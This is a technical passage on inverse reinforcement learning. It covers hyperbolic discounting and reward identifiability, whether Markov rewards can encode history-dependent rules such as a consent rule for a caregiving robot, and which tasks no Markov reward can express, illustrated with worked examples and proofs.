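The models so far discount *exponentially*, with the same discount factor for every day of waiting. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive evidence that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. It gives a reward *t* days away the weight

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1 + kt}$$

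where *k* measures impatience. The first day of waiting reduces the weight a lot, and later days reduce it less and less. With *k* = 0.2, it accounts for the person who would wait an extra day for £110 instead of £100 a month from now, but not today:

| When she chooses | £100 | £110 a day later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days before the £100 is due | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| On the day it is due | 100 | 91.67 |

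Exponential discounting is the only kind that never reverses a preference in this way.

This makes it unclear what the best policy is. Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a gym membership. Buying it gives −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later gives 30. The person can also go home for 0 instead of buying or exercising. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather leave. She might deal with this in one of three ways:

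- A *resolute* agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. She buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* agent always assumes that she will follow her current plan. She buys the membership and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent foresees that she won't exercise. She goes home without buying anything.

With exponential discounting, all three would act in the same way.

Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of these agents in environments that always end after a limited number of steps. They prove that the behaviour of a naive or sophisticated agent determines the reward up to a form of shaping adapted to that type of agent. Like ordinary shaping, it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. However, no simple formula gives the new rewards, so the observer has to calculate them backwards from the last step. It remains an open problem how far a resolute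 agent's behaviour determines its reward.

They also prove that this ambiguity matters if a machine has to predict what the person would do if she discounted future rewards differently. In almost any such environment, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under her own discounting but different behaviour under the other kind. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting reduce a reward by the same factor over the first step.

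In the gym example, a naive agent would behave the same way if she got 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 afterwards. In both cases, buying is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising is worth 1 less. Suppose a machine is meant to help her act on consistent preferences, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the original rewards, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, so the machine should encourage her to do it. Under the new ones, she likes owning a membership and dislikes exercise, so it should not intervene. An observer can't tell from her behaviour which rewards she has, even if the observer knows exactly how she discounts.

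### Inferring the bias along with the reward

An observer who doesn't know how a person discounts the future can try to infer that too. Steinhardt and Evans simulate this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The work has a utility of -1 for her, and the observer wants to know how much she values finishing. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but a hyperbolic discounter may put it off every day because tomorrow's work always seems less unpleasant than today's.

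Alice put off a task for six days and finished it on the last day. One program modelled her as optimal apart from random noise. After the six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to finishing not being worth the effort to her. When she finished, it inferred that her choices had been very noisy, and its estimate of how much she valued finishing returned to roughly where it had started. A second program also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

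This approach builds on *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), in which Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and how she discounts future rewards. When they asked people to infer preferences from the same choices, people, like the program, attributed some of the choices to systematic errors instead of unusual tastes.

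Such programs avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because they consider only a short list of planners, none of which is anti-rational. The list is a normative assumption, and it can omit the demonstrator's actual bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. If hyperbolic discounting is the only bias on the program's list, it might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night.

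### A preference about time is not a rule about the past

Hyperbolic discounting affects only how an agent weighs future rewards, so it does not make her choices depend on her history, although it may seem to. Skalse and Abate point out that the preferences of naive and sophisticated agents in a given state do not depend on what happened before. At the gym, both would rather go home, whether they bought the membership or found it in the street. Stationary policies are therefore enough for both.

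A resolute agent may need slightly more information in the state, because she weighs rewards as she did at the start and so has to know how many steps have passed. Adding a clock to the state would provide that. But a clock wouldn't help the caregiving robot that may act only if the patient's last signal was consent, since the clock would show the same time whether the patient consented or refused an hour ago.

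## Can a reward function encode a rule that depends on the past?

A tenant's obligation to pay rent today depends on whether she has already paid it this month. Daniel Kasenberg, who works on machine ethics, uses this example in a blog post, *AI Ethics* (2017), to explain a problem with IRL. The rent rule is a *temporal rule*, meaning that what it requires at one moment depends on what happened earlier. Unless the state shows whether the tenant has paid, a Markov reward gives her as much for a second payment as for the first.

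In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) use this problem to argue against the proposal by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark to align machines with human values through IRL. They conclude that IRL by itself can't learn rules that depend on the past, even from a demonstrator who never breaks them. Their proof uses an environment with only three states.

### Two rules on a three-state loop

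The environment works like a shuttle that runs between two end stops, $s_0$ and $s_2$, by way of a middle stop, $s_1$. Every action has a certain outcome:

| Stop | Action | Next stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_0$ | $a_0$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | $a_2$ | $s_0$ |
| $s_2$ | $a_0$ | $s_1$ |

Four statements, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, are true at some stops and false at others. *p* is true only at $s_0$, *q* only at $s_1$, and both *r* and *s* only at $s_2$. The agent has to obey two rules:

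- If *p* holds, the agent must make *q* hold at the next step and *r* at the step after that.
- If *s* holds, the agent must make *q* hold at the next step, and *r* must not hold at the step after that.

A shuttle that arrives at the middle, $s_1$, from $s_0$ has to go on to $s_2$, and one that arrives from $s_2$ has to go on to $s_0$. Starting from $s_0$, the correct actions are $a_0, a_1, a_0, a_2$, repeated forever, so the correct action at $s_1$ alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$.

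Arnold and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Whatever the Markov reward, some stationary deterministic policy maximises it.
2. A stationary deterministic policy takes the same action on every visit to $s_1$.
3. The rules require different actions on alternate visits.
4. Therefore no Markov reward on these three states captures the behaviour that obeys the rules.

They add that any stationary policy breaks the rules at $s_1$ half the time, whether it always takes the same action there or chooses at random.

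### How often a stationary policy breaks the rules

The figure of one half is correct if we compare the policy's choice with the demonstrator's each time she visits $s_1$. She arrives from each end equally often, so a policy that always chooses $a_1$ agrees with her on every other visit.

A machine that follows the policy makes its own journey, however, and its own choices determine which end it arrives from next. Suppose it chooses $a_1$ with probability *x* on every visit. After choosing $a_1$ it comes back from $s_2$, and the rules then require $a_2$. After choosing $a_2$ it comes back from $s_0$, and the rules require $a_1$. So it breaks a rule exactly when it makes the same choice twice in a row, which happens with probability

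$$x^2 + (1-x)^2$$

| Probability of choosing $a_1$ | Share of visits to $s_1$ that break a rule |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 82% |
| 1 | 100% in the long run |

No stationary policy can therefore do better than half, and only one that chooses by flipping a fair coin does that well. A machine that always chooses $a_1$ gets its first visit right if it starts from $s_0$. After that it moves back and forth between $s_1$ and $s_2$ forever, breaking a rule every time it leaves the middle state. This correction makes the case against stationary policies stronger than Arnold and colleagues claimed.

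### The rewards that fit say nothing

The conclusion does not follow from the third step of the argument, because the theorem about stationary policies allows a policy with memory to be equally good. For example, every policy is optimal under the zero reward, including one that alternates at $s_1$. Some Markov rewards therefore fit the demonstrator, and the important question is whether any of them also makes turning back a worse choice.

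To find out, write $R_{12}$ for the reward for moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and label the other three moves in the same way. Whichever action the agent takes at $s_1$, it is back there two steps later. Choosing $a_1$ is therefore worth $R_{12} + \gamma R_{21} + \gamma^2 V^*(s_1)$, and choosing $a_2$ is worth $R_{10} + \gamma R_{01} + \gamma^2 V^*(s_1)$. An agent that alternates takes both actions, and it can be optimal only if both are best. The last terms are identical, so this requires

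$$R_{12} + \gamma R_{21} = R_{10} + \gamma R_{01}$$

For the correct behaviour to be optimal, the round trip to $s_2$ must give exactly as much reward as the round trip to $s_0$. An agent then does equally well by always going to $s_2$, always going to $s_0$ or choosing between them at random. Every reward function that makes the correct behaviour optimal therefore makes every other policy optimal too.

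Every reward function that satisfies the equation is a shaped version of the zero reward, even if it looks informative. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the agent gets 9 for entering $s_2$, −10 for leaving it and 0 for the other two moves. The round trip has a return of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as the trip to $s_0$, because this reward function is the zero reward shaped by a potential of 10 at $s_2$.

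The argument also applies beyond the loop, to any rule that requires different actions in the same state at different times. Those actions must have equal value under any Markov reward that makes obedience optimal. The reward can still rule out another action. Suppose the shuttle could also wait at $s_1$, which the rules forbid. A penalty of 1 for waiting, and 0 for everything else, would make obedience optimal and waiting suboptimal. A Markov reward can therefore encode the part of a rule that applies on every visit, such as "never wait here", but not the part that depends on the past.

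Assuming that the demonstrator is noisy doesn't help. An observer who fits a Boltzmann policy sees $a_1$ on half of the visits to $s_1$ and $a_2$ on the other half, and infers that the demonstrator is indifferent between them. More data only makes the observer more certain of this, even though the demonstrator never makes a mistake and anyone who knew the rules could predict each of her actions.

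In practice the result could be worse than indifference. If the record starts from $s_0$ and contains 101 visits to $s_1$, a demonstrator who makes no mistakes chooses $a_1$ 51 times and $a_2$ 50 times. With β = 1, the observer infers that $a_1$ is worth about 0.02 more than $a_2$. A machine that then computes the best policy for this reward will choose $a_1$ every time and break a rule on every visit after its first. This is the worst policy in the table above.

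The record contains evidence that the demonstrator's choice at $s_1$ depends on where she came from. If she chose at random, the chance that she would obey the rules on ten visits in a row would be 1 in 1,024. But an IRL program that only compares Markov rewards won't find this evidence, because under all of them her choice at $s_1$ is independent of where she came from. Someone has to test that assumption separately.

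### The consent experiment

A year later, Kasenberg and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation of the caregiving robot, which should help a patient if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. The state specifies whether the robot gave care at the previous step and whether the patient is now signalling consent, withdrawing it, or doing neither, so there are six possible states. At each step the robot can give care or not. The patient consents with probability 0.1 and withdraws consent with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the robot does.

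In each trial, a program that knew the rule demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps. An IRL algorithm from BURLAP, a software library for reinforcement learning and planning, used the demonstrations to infer a reward function with one feature for each of the six states. A robot then acted on the inferred reward for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In all 500 trials, the robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding it when the patient wanted it.

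Kasenberg and colleagues explain this result in the same way as the loop. The right action depends on the last signal, which the state records only at the moment it occurs. But their description of the experiment suggests a different explanation, which is an inference and not a published finding.

### A stationary policy that obeys the consent rule

The state doesn't record the patient's last signal, but it does record the robot's last action. A robot that has obeyed the rule so far can use that action as a reminder:

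| Signal now | Care at the previous step? | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Yes or no | Give care |
| Withdrawal | Yes or no | Don't give care |
| None | Yes | Give care |
| None | No | Don't give care |

The rule, as Kasenberg and colleagues formalise it, requires nothing before the patient's first signal. If the patient consents at step 3, the robot gives care at that step. At step 4 there is no signal, but the state shows that the robot has just given care, so it gives care again. This continues until the patient withdraws consent. The robot then stops, and the state at the next step shows that it has stopped. The policy never breaks the rule, and it is stationary because it uses only the current state.

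A Markov reward can also encourage it, by giving the robot 1 for taking the action in the table and 0 for any other action. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the table forever is worth 10, and a single wrong action followed by a return to the table is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Following the table is therefore strictly better in every state. Unlike the rewards that fit the loop, this one distinguishes obedience from disobedience. It also meets Kasenberg and colleagues' definition of a Markov reward.

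In the loop, by contrast, the shuttle reaches $s_1$ by action $a_0$ from either end, and nothing at $s_1$ shows which end it came from.

### Why the robot still failed

The six features offer a likelier reason for the robot's failure. With one feature per state, the inferred reward is a number for each state and can't depend on the action. Oh's derivation of Ng and Russell's condition shows that, with such a reward, an action matters only through the next state it leads to. In the consent experiment, the next state consists of a record of the action just taken and a random signal. Neither depends on the present state, so the action value is

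$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\, V^*(s')$$

The first term is the same for both actions, and the second is the same in all six states, so the action that is best in one state is best in all of them. The inferred reward could make the robot always give care, never give care, or be indifferent, but no choice of six numbers could make it respond to a signal. Attaching the rewards to the state the robot enters, instead of the one it leaves, wouldn't change this.

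The reported error rates roughly match this explanation. A robot that always gives care is wrong whenever the last signal was a withdrawal, which is half the time in the long run. Each trial tested the robot for only 900 steps, so the share of errors would vary by chance between trials. If the patient is equally likely to start out wanting care or not, the shares over 500 trials should range from about 36% to 64%. If the patient always starts out not wanting care, and the robot learns to always give care in some trials and never give it in others, the range is about 30% to 70%.

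This weakness doesn't depend on which IRL algorithm the library used, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of the six state features. Abbeel and Ng's method, for example, looks for a robot whose feature totals match the demonstrator's. Because the patient's signals are random, the demonstrator's record contains every signal equally often after care and after no care. A robot can match those totals exactly by choosing at the start of each run, with the right probability, whether to give care throughout or not at all. This robot would ignore the patient's signals completely, yet it would earn as much as the demonstrator under any reward function on the six states.

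Abbeel and Ng mention in a footnote that their algorithms work equally well with features of states and actions together, which would mean twelve features here instead of six. Suppose the demonstrator repeats its last action until the first signal arrives. Then it never gives care just after a withdrawal, for example, or starts giving care without a signal. A robot that matched all twelve totals exactly could never do these things either, so it would obey the rule. The published experiment didn't try this, and an algorithm working from limited data might still do badly. But the experiment's failure is not evidence that Markov rewards in general can't encode the consent rule in this environment.

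A small change to the environment would make the original point hold again. If the state recorded only the patient's current signal, the robot could not tell what the patient had last signalled on the 80% of steps without a signal. It could respond correctly to every signal but would be right only half the time on the other steps, so the best stationary policy would be wrong on 40% of all steps. The same problem would arise if the robot sometimes had to stop and recharge. After recharging, it would be in the same state whether the patient still wanted care or had withdrawn consent an hour ago, and any Markov reward that fitted an obedient demonstrator would have to make both actions equally valuable in that state.

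What the state records thus partly determines whether a rule depends on the past. A nurse who hangs a card on the door when a patient consents can follow the consent rule by checking for the card, and a tenant with a rent book can follow the rent rule by reading the last entry.

### One remembered bit

This suggests an obvious reply to the whole argument, which is to add the missing information to the state. For the loop, a single bit is enough. Replace $s_1$ with two states, one for arriving from $s_0$ and one for arriving from $s_2$, and give the shuttle a reward of 1 whenever it passes through the middle without turning back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action values at the middle are:

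| Arrived from | Go to $s_2$ | Go to $s_0$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_0$ | 5.26 | 4.26 |
| $s_2$ | 4.26 | 5.26 |

Correct passes earn a reward of 1 every two steps, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. Turning back earns nothing immediately and delays later rewards by two steps, so its total is 0.81 × 5.26 ≈ 4.26. Alternating is now the only optimal behaviour, and the policy that produces it is stationary in the enlarged set of states.

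An IRL program that is given the four states can learn this reward from demonstrations in the usual way. The usual ambiguity remains, because a penalty of 1 for each turn back would explain the same journeys as a reward of 1 for each correct pass. The two could lead to different behaviour if someone built a depot where the shuttle could park forever for a reward of 0. The shuttle would keep running under the reward for correct passes, but under the penalty it would have no reason not to park. The demonstrations therefore don't show whether the shuttle must serve both ends or must only avoid turning back.

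The bit must record the part of the past that the rule depends on. An engineer thinking of the consent robot might store the shuttle's last action, but this would not help, because the last action before $s_1$ is always $a_0$. The program would still return a reward function, without warning that the necessary information was missing.

### Who decides what to remember?

Arnold and colleagues anticipated the reply, and accept that their example may look contrived and that a real agent might have all the information it needs. But obeying every conceivable rule would require each state to contain the agent's entire history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from one occasion to another. Arnold and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. "Moral grouping" would start from full histories and merge those that are morally alike. "Moral splitting" would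 start from ordinary states and divide those that differ in some morally relevant part of their history, as the extra bit does for $s_1$. They argue that either process would have to come from outside IRL.

Kasenberg and colleagues develop this into an answer to anyone who thinks IRL is sufficient for learning norms. A *norm* is a rule of conduct that members of a group are expected to follow. Such a person, they write, must be relying on at least one of three assumptions:

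- *Foresight.* The designers will put every morally relevant fact about the past into the state. Kasenberg and colleagues think this is almost certainly false for robots that deal with people in general settings. Knowing which facts a norm will depend on is, in their view, virtually the same as knowing the norm, and then nobody would need IRL.
- *Total recall.* The state will include everything that could turn out to matter. The only limit that anyone can set in advance is the agent's whole history, which makes the number of states infinite.
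- *Learned memory.* The machine will work out what to remember as it learns. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that this could succeed, but they point out that it is exactly what their own method does. That method, *norm inference*, learns a logical formula in place of a reward function and converts it into an automaton that supplies the memory.

The answer to foresight is right that an observer of tenants can't be expected to guess every relevant fact, but it wrongly equates the relevant fact with the norm. Once the shuttle has a record of where it came from, it can follow any of four deterministic policies at the middle: always go to $s_2$, always go to $s_0$, always carry on, or always turn back. Demonstrations are still needed to show which is correct. Knowing the fact also doesn't settle how much the norm matters compared with other things, for example whether the robot should ignore a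 withdrawal of consent when the patient is choking. And the same fact can be relevant to several norms, since the patient's last signal might determine whether the robot may enter the room or share medical records as well as whether it may give care.

A designer can also include facts in the state without knowing which of them matter. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so twenty of them multiply it by about a million. That is too many to treat separately, but a reward built from features, like Abbeel and Ng's, doesn't need a separate value for each one. Foresight is therefore more plausible in a narrow job, where a hospital could list a few dozen facts that its rules are likely to depend on, than for a household robot that might encounter any rule.

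Storing the history in the state works badly even when the history is short. Suppose the consent robot's state held only the patient's signals from the last ten steps. The state could then take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 values, and about 11% of the time all ten steps would be silent, so the record still wouldn't show what the patient wanted. Storing one bit for the patient's last signal would solve the problem completely with six states.

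A robot arm with continuous joint angles is never in the same state twice, and programs handle this by using features that treat similar states alike. They could do the same with histories, so the objection that a machine would never repeat a state is weaker than it sounds. The features would then do the moral grouping that Arnold and colleagues describe. Someone or something must supply those features, which again raises the question of who knows which parts of the past matter.

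Norm inference also depends on having the right basic statements in the state, such as "the patient is consenting now". Kasenberg and colleagues admit this, and note that IRL depends on features in much the same way. Their method removes the need to say in advance which combinations of those statements over time are worth remembering. That is an advantage over standard IRL, but a method that learned a memory together with a reward would share it.

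### How much of the objection survives?

Several researchers have since built methods of that kind and describe them as IRL. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer *reward machines* from expert behaviour. These are finite automata that track the relevant history and issue rewards according to their current node. They had to add history to the demonstrations and define a new space of possible rewards, and they report that an agent acting on the result performs well. In the dissertation *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte learns tasks that a demonstrator either completes or fails, and treats them within IRL as rewards with added memory.

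*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) also describes a program that learns a reward-issuing automaton, and it suggests that tasks with history-dependent rewards may be more common in practice than tasks without them. The program receives rewards as it experiments, but an IRL observer has only demonstrations without rewards, so the program's success doesn't show that IRL could do the same.

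These methods support the concession that learned memory could work. They also limit the 2017 argument, which holds for IRL with a fixed set of states that omit something the rule depends on, but not for every method that infers rewards from behaviour. Kasenberg and colleagues similarly restricted their claim to IRL "in its standard formulation", and in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, Kasenberg (2018) says only that reward-based approaches "may be incapable" of representing such norms.

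The loop also shows how demonstrations could guide the choice of memory. Without memory, the best a program can do is give each choice at $s_1$ a probability of 50%. If it stores where the shuttle came from, it can predict each choice with certainty, which makes the record of ten visits 1,024 times as probable. A program could try many candidate facts and keep those that improve its predictions, but it would need enough data to rule out coincidences. Out of 1,000 irrelevant facts that are true or false at random on each visit, about two would match ten choices perfectly, either directly or in reverse. After twenty visits, the chance that any of them still matched would be about 1 in 500.

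More data of the same kind won't separate facts that always occur together in the demonstrations. If every journey starts at $s_0$, the shuttle arrives at $s_1$ from $s_0$ on odd-numbered visits and from $s_2$ on even-numbered ones. A program that remembered only whether the visit was odd or even would predict the demonstrator's moves perfectly. But if the same program controlled a shuttle that started from $s_2$, the shuttle would turn back on its first visit to $s_1$ and break the rule.

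## Which other tasks can no reward function express?

No Markov reward could express the shuttle task on the three-state loop because the state didn't show where the agent had come from. Markov rewards also can't express some tasks that don't depend on the past. If a task only asks for one particular stationary deterministic policy, a suitable reward function always exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, construct one by assigning a reward of 1 to the policy's action in each state and −1 to any other action. But a suitable reward function may not exist when several policies are acceptable, or when the task treats some mistakes as worse than others.

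### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner only through a reward function. They consider three kinds of task:

- A *set of acceptable policies*. The reward must make every policy in the set optimal from the start state, and every other policy worse.
- An *ordering of policies*, which can also rank failures. In a grid with a goal and a fire, standing still and walking into the fire both miss the goal, but the fire is worse.
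- An *ordering of trajectories*, which ranks individual runs, for example by whether the agent reaches the goal within thirty steps.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that, in some environments, no Markov reward can capture. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the result for sets of policies too strongly, as if it held in every finite environment. It fails in an environment with one state and two actions, where a reward can favour the first action, the second or neither, and these three cases cover every possible set of policies.

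### A drug trial with two patients

One of the counterexamples resembles the logical operation *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose a robot alternates between two patients forever, giving either a drug or a placebo at each visit. For a trial, one patient should always get the drug and the other always the placebo, but either patient can be the one who gets the drug. Of the four stationary deterministic policies, only drug–placebo (DP) and placebo–drug (PD) are acceptable, which rules out DD and PP.

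Let $d_1$ and $p_1$ be the rewards for giving the first patient the drug or the placebo, and $d_2$ and $p_2$ the same for the second. If the robot starts with the first patient, the return of DP is $(d_1 + \gamma p_2)/(1-\gamma^2)$, and the other returns have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

$$V_{DP} + V_{PD} = \frac{d_1 + p_1 + \gamma(d_2 + p_2)}{1-\gamma^2} = V_{DD} + V_{PP}$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help either.

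An observer who watches the robot follow DP can still find a reward that fits its behaviour but doesn't express the task. One such reward assigns 1 to giving the first patient the drug and 1 to giving the second the placebo. If the first patient develops an allergy to the drug, the robot should give the drug to the second patient instead, but a machine with the learned reward would give both patients the placebo.

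A reward function can express some of these tasks if acceptable policies only have to beat unacceptable ones and need not be equally good. Suppose at least one patient must get the drug, so only PP is unacceptable. With a reward of 1 for each dose and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 10 for DD, 5.26 for DP, 4.74 for PD and 0 for PP. Every acceptable policy beats PP, but the robot gets the highest return by treating both patients. By the equation above, any reward function that made the three acceptable policies equally good would make PP just as good.

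Abel and colleagues' other example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The acceptable policies are to go up everywhere, down everywhere, left everywhere or right everywhere. If the agent might start in any cell, a reward function that makes all four policies optimal also makes every direction optimal in every cell, so policies that change direction from cell to cell are optimal too.

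The obstacle is different when the agent always starts in the same cell in the middle of the grid and never slips. A reward of 0 for moving straight away from that cell and −1 for any other move makes the agent walk in a straight line. But an agent that walks up from the start and would turn left in a cell it never visits gets the same return as one that would go up everywhere, so no reward can exclude the first without also excluding the second.

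### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a Markov reward can express a given task. The time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. For a set of acceptable policies, the test works as follows:

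1. Compute the weights for every acceptable policy and for its *neighbours*, the unacceptable policies that differ from it in only one state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and to beat every neighbour by at least ε.
3. Use linear programming to find the rewards, within fixed limits, that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

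Checking the neighbours is enough because an agent can improve any suboptimal policy one state at a time until it is optimal. A series of improvements that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour before entering it, so no unacceptable policy can be better than all the neighbours. With 20 states and 3 actions there are about 3.5 billion policies, but each has at most 40 neighbours to check.

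The researchers ran the test on randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They varied six properties, such as the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies, and tried 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward function could express. The share that a reward function could express fell as the policies within a set differed more from each other.

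A count helps explain this. If every policy visits every state, a Markov reward determines which actions are best in each state, and any combination of those actions is optimal. So if exactly two policies are optimal, they must differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, that is true of 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs, or 10%. But people don't choose tasks at random. "Never step into the fire" allows any combination of safe actions, so a Markov reward can express it. Inexpressible sets were common in the experiment, but that doesn't show that inexpressible tasks are common in practice.

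### Several objectives, risk and the ability to return

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, because a machine in a complex environment may never find the best policy. They show that most tasks of three broad kinds have no such reward function.

A *multi-objective* task combines several reward functions by some rule. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. Suppose a robot can help one of two patients at each step, and the rule is to maximize the smaller of their two expected totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, always helping the same patient gives one 10 and the other 0, while tossing a coin at each step gives both an expected 5. The rule ranks the coin toss first, but any weighted sum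 puts it halfway between the other two policies.

In a *risk-sensitive* task, certainty matters as well as a high average. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the return of one must be a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. A Markov reward therefore can't reproduce the square root of another reward's return.

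A *modal* task depends on what the agent could do, as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose a robot explores a building where the east door locks behind it. A penalty for going through that door expresses the task, but in another building the west door may lock instead. Skalse and Abate prove that some ordinary reward expresses a modal task in each environment, but no single reward does so in all of them, unless the task didn't really depend on what was possible.

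Skalse and Abate object that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward. The objection matters less for classical IRL, where the observer already knows the transition probabilities. But a machine that has learned only to avoid the east door will get locked out of the second building.

### The axioms behind a reward

Against these examples stands the *reward hypothesis*, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what it requires of someone's preferences. They start from preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and use five axioms:

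1. *Completeness*: she can compare any two options, even if she is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
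5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step *t* before two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a number γ(*t*) from 0 to 1.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic axioms, which guarantee that a utility *u* represents her preferences. The fifth then says that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward represents them, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

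The varying discount factor came from earlier work by Pitis (2019). *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* derived a similar formula from seven axioms and showed that a fixed discount factor excludes some reasonable preferences. In the paper's example, someone walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that match the best choices give a utility of −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one. These rewards identify the best behaviour but reverse the order of these two worse options.

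### Which failures memory can repair

The first four axioms are already enough for a reward that depends on the whole history, because a designer can make each step's reward equal to the increase in *u*. A task that breaks only the fifth axiom therefore becomes expressible once the state contains enough of the past. More memory doesn't help if a task breaks one of the other axioms, or an assumption behind them:

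| Task | What it breaks | Does adding history help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give one patient the drug and the other the placebo | Axiom 5 | Yes, store the last treatment |
| Don't change direction during a walk | Axiom 5 | Yes, store the last direction |
| Have a policy of going the same way in every cell, visited or not | The assumption that policies with the same outcomes are equally good | No |
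| Maximise the expected square root of the total reward | Axiom 5 | Yes, store the running total |
| Maximise the average minus a penalty for variance | Independence | Not for the full ranking |
| Raise the smaller of two expected totals | Independence | No |
| Consider speed only between equally safe plans | Continuity | No |
| Keep average harm below a limit | Independence and continuity | No |
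| Always be able to return | The assumption that goals concern only histories | No |

The fifth axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference but not to reverse it. In the drug trial, the first patient's treatment determines which treatment is better for the second, so the preference reverses. If the state stores the last treatment, a reward of 1 for giving the other treatment expresses the task.

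The square root causes a similar reversal. Someone with nothing so far prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, since √5 ≈ 2.24 is more than half of √11, about 1.66. If she already has 100, the sure option is worth √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble about 10.27, so she takes the gamble. A machine that stores the running total can get the increase in its square root as a reward at each step. (With discounting, it also needs a clock.)

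The rule about the two patients is different, because no reward based on histories can express it, however much memory the reward has. Suppose the robot tosses a coin once, at the start, and then always helps the patient who won. Each patient's expected total is 5, so the rule ranks this above choosing either patient outright. But every run that follows the toss is identical to one in which the robot chose that patient without a toss, so the reward can't count the toss's fairness.

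Bowling and colleagues give an example of a variance penalty in which the agent first gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it got. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that adding to the state solves it. This fix works for the best policy, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. With a penalty of 10 times the variance, a certain 1 scores higher than a certain 0. Mixing each option half and half with another 0 reverses the order, because the first then scores 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 while the second still scores 0.

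Strict priorities violate continuity, because someone who puts safety first would reject even a tiny extra chance of an accident in exchange for speed. The modal task fails because a robot that never tries the door has the same history whether or not the door was locked, so the state would have to include what is possible as well as what has happened.

The axioms therefore state precisely what the reward hypothesis assumes, but whether people's goals satisfy them remains an open question. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour often violates the standard axioms, but reply that people's goals are distinct from the behaviour they use to pursue them. This defence may satisfy a designer who can state her goals, but an IRL observer has only the behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that IRL may give inadequate results unless the observer is sure that the person's preferences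 satisfy the axioms.

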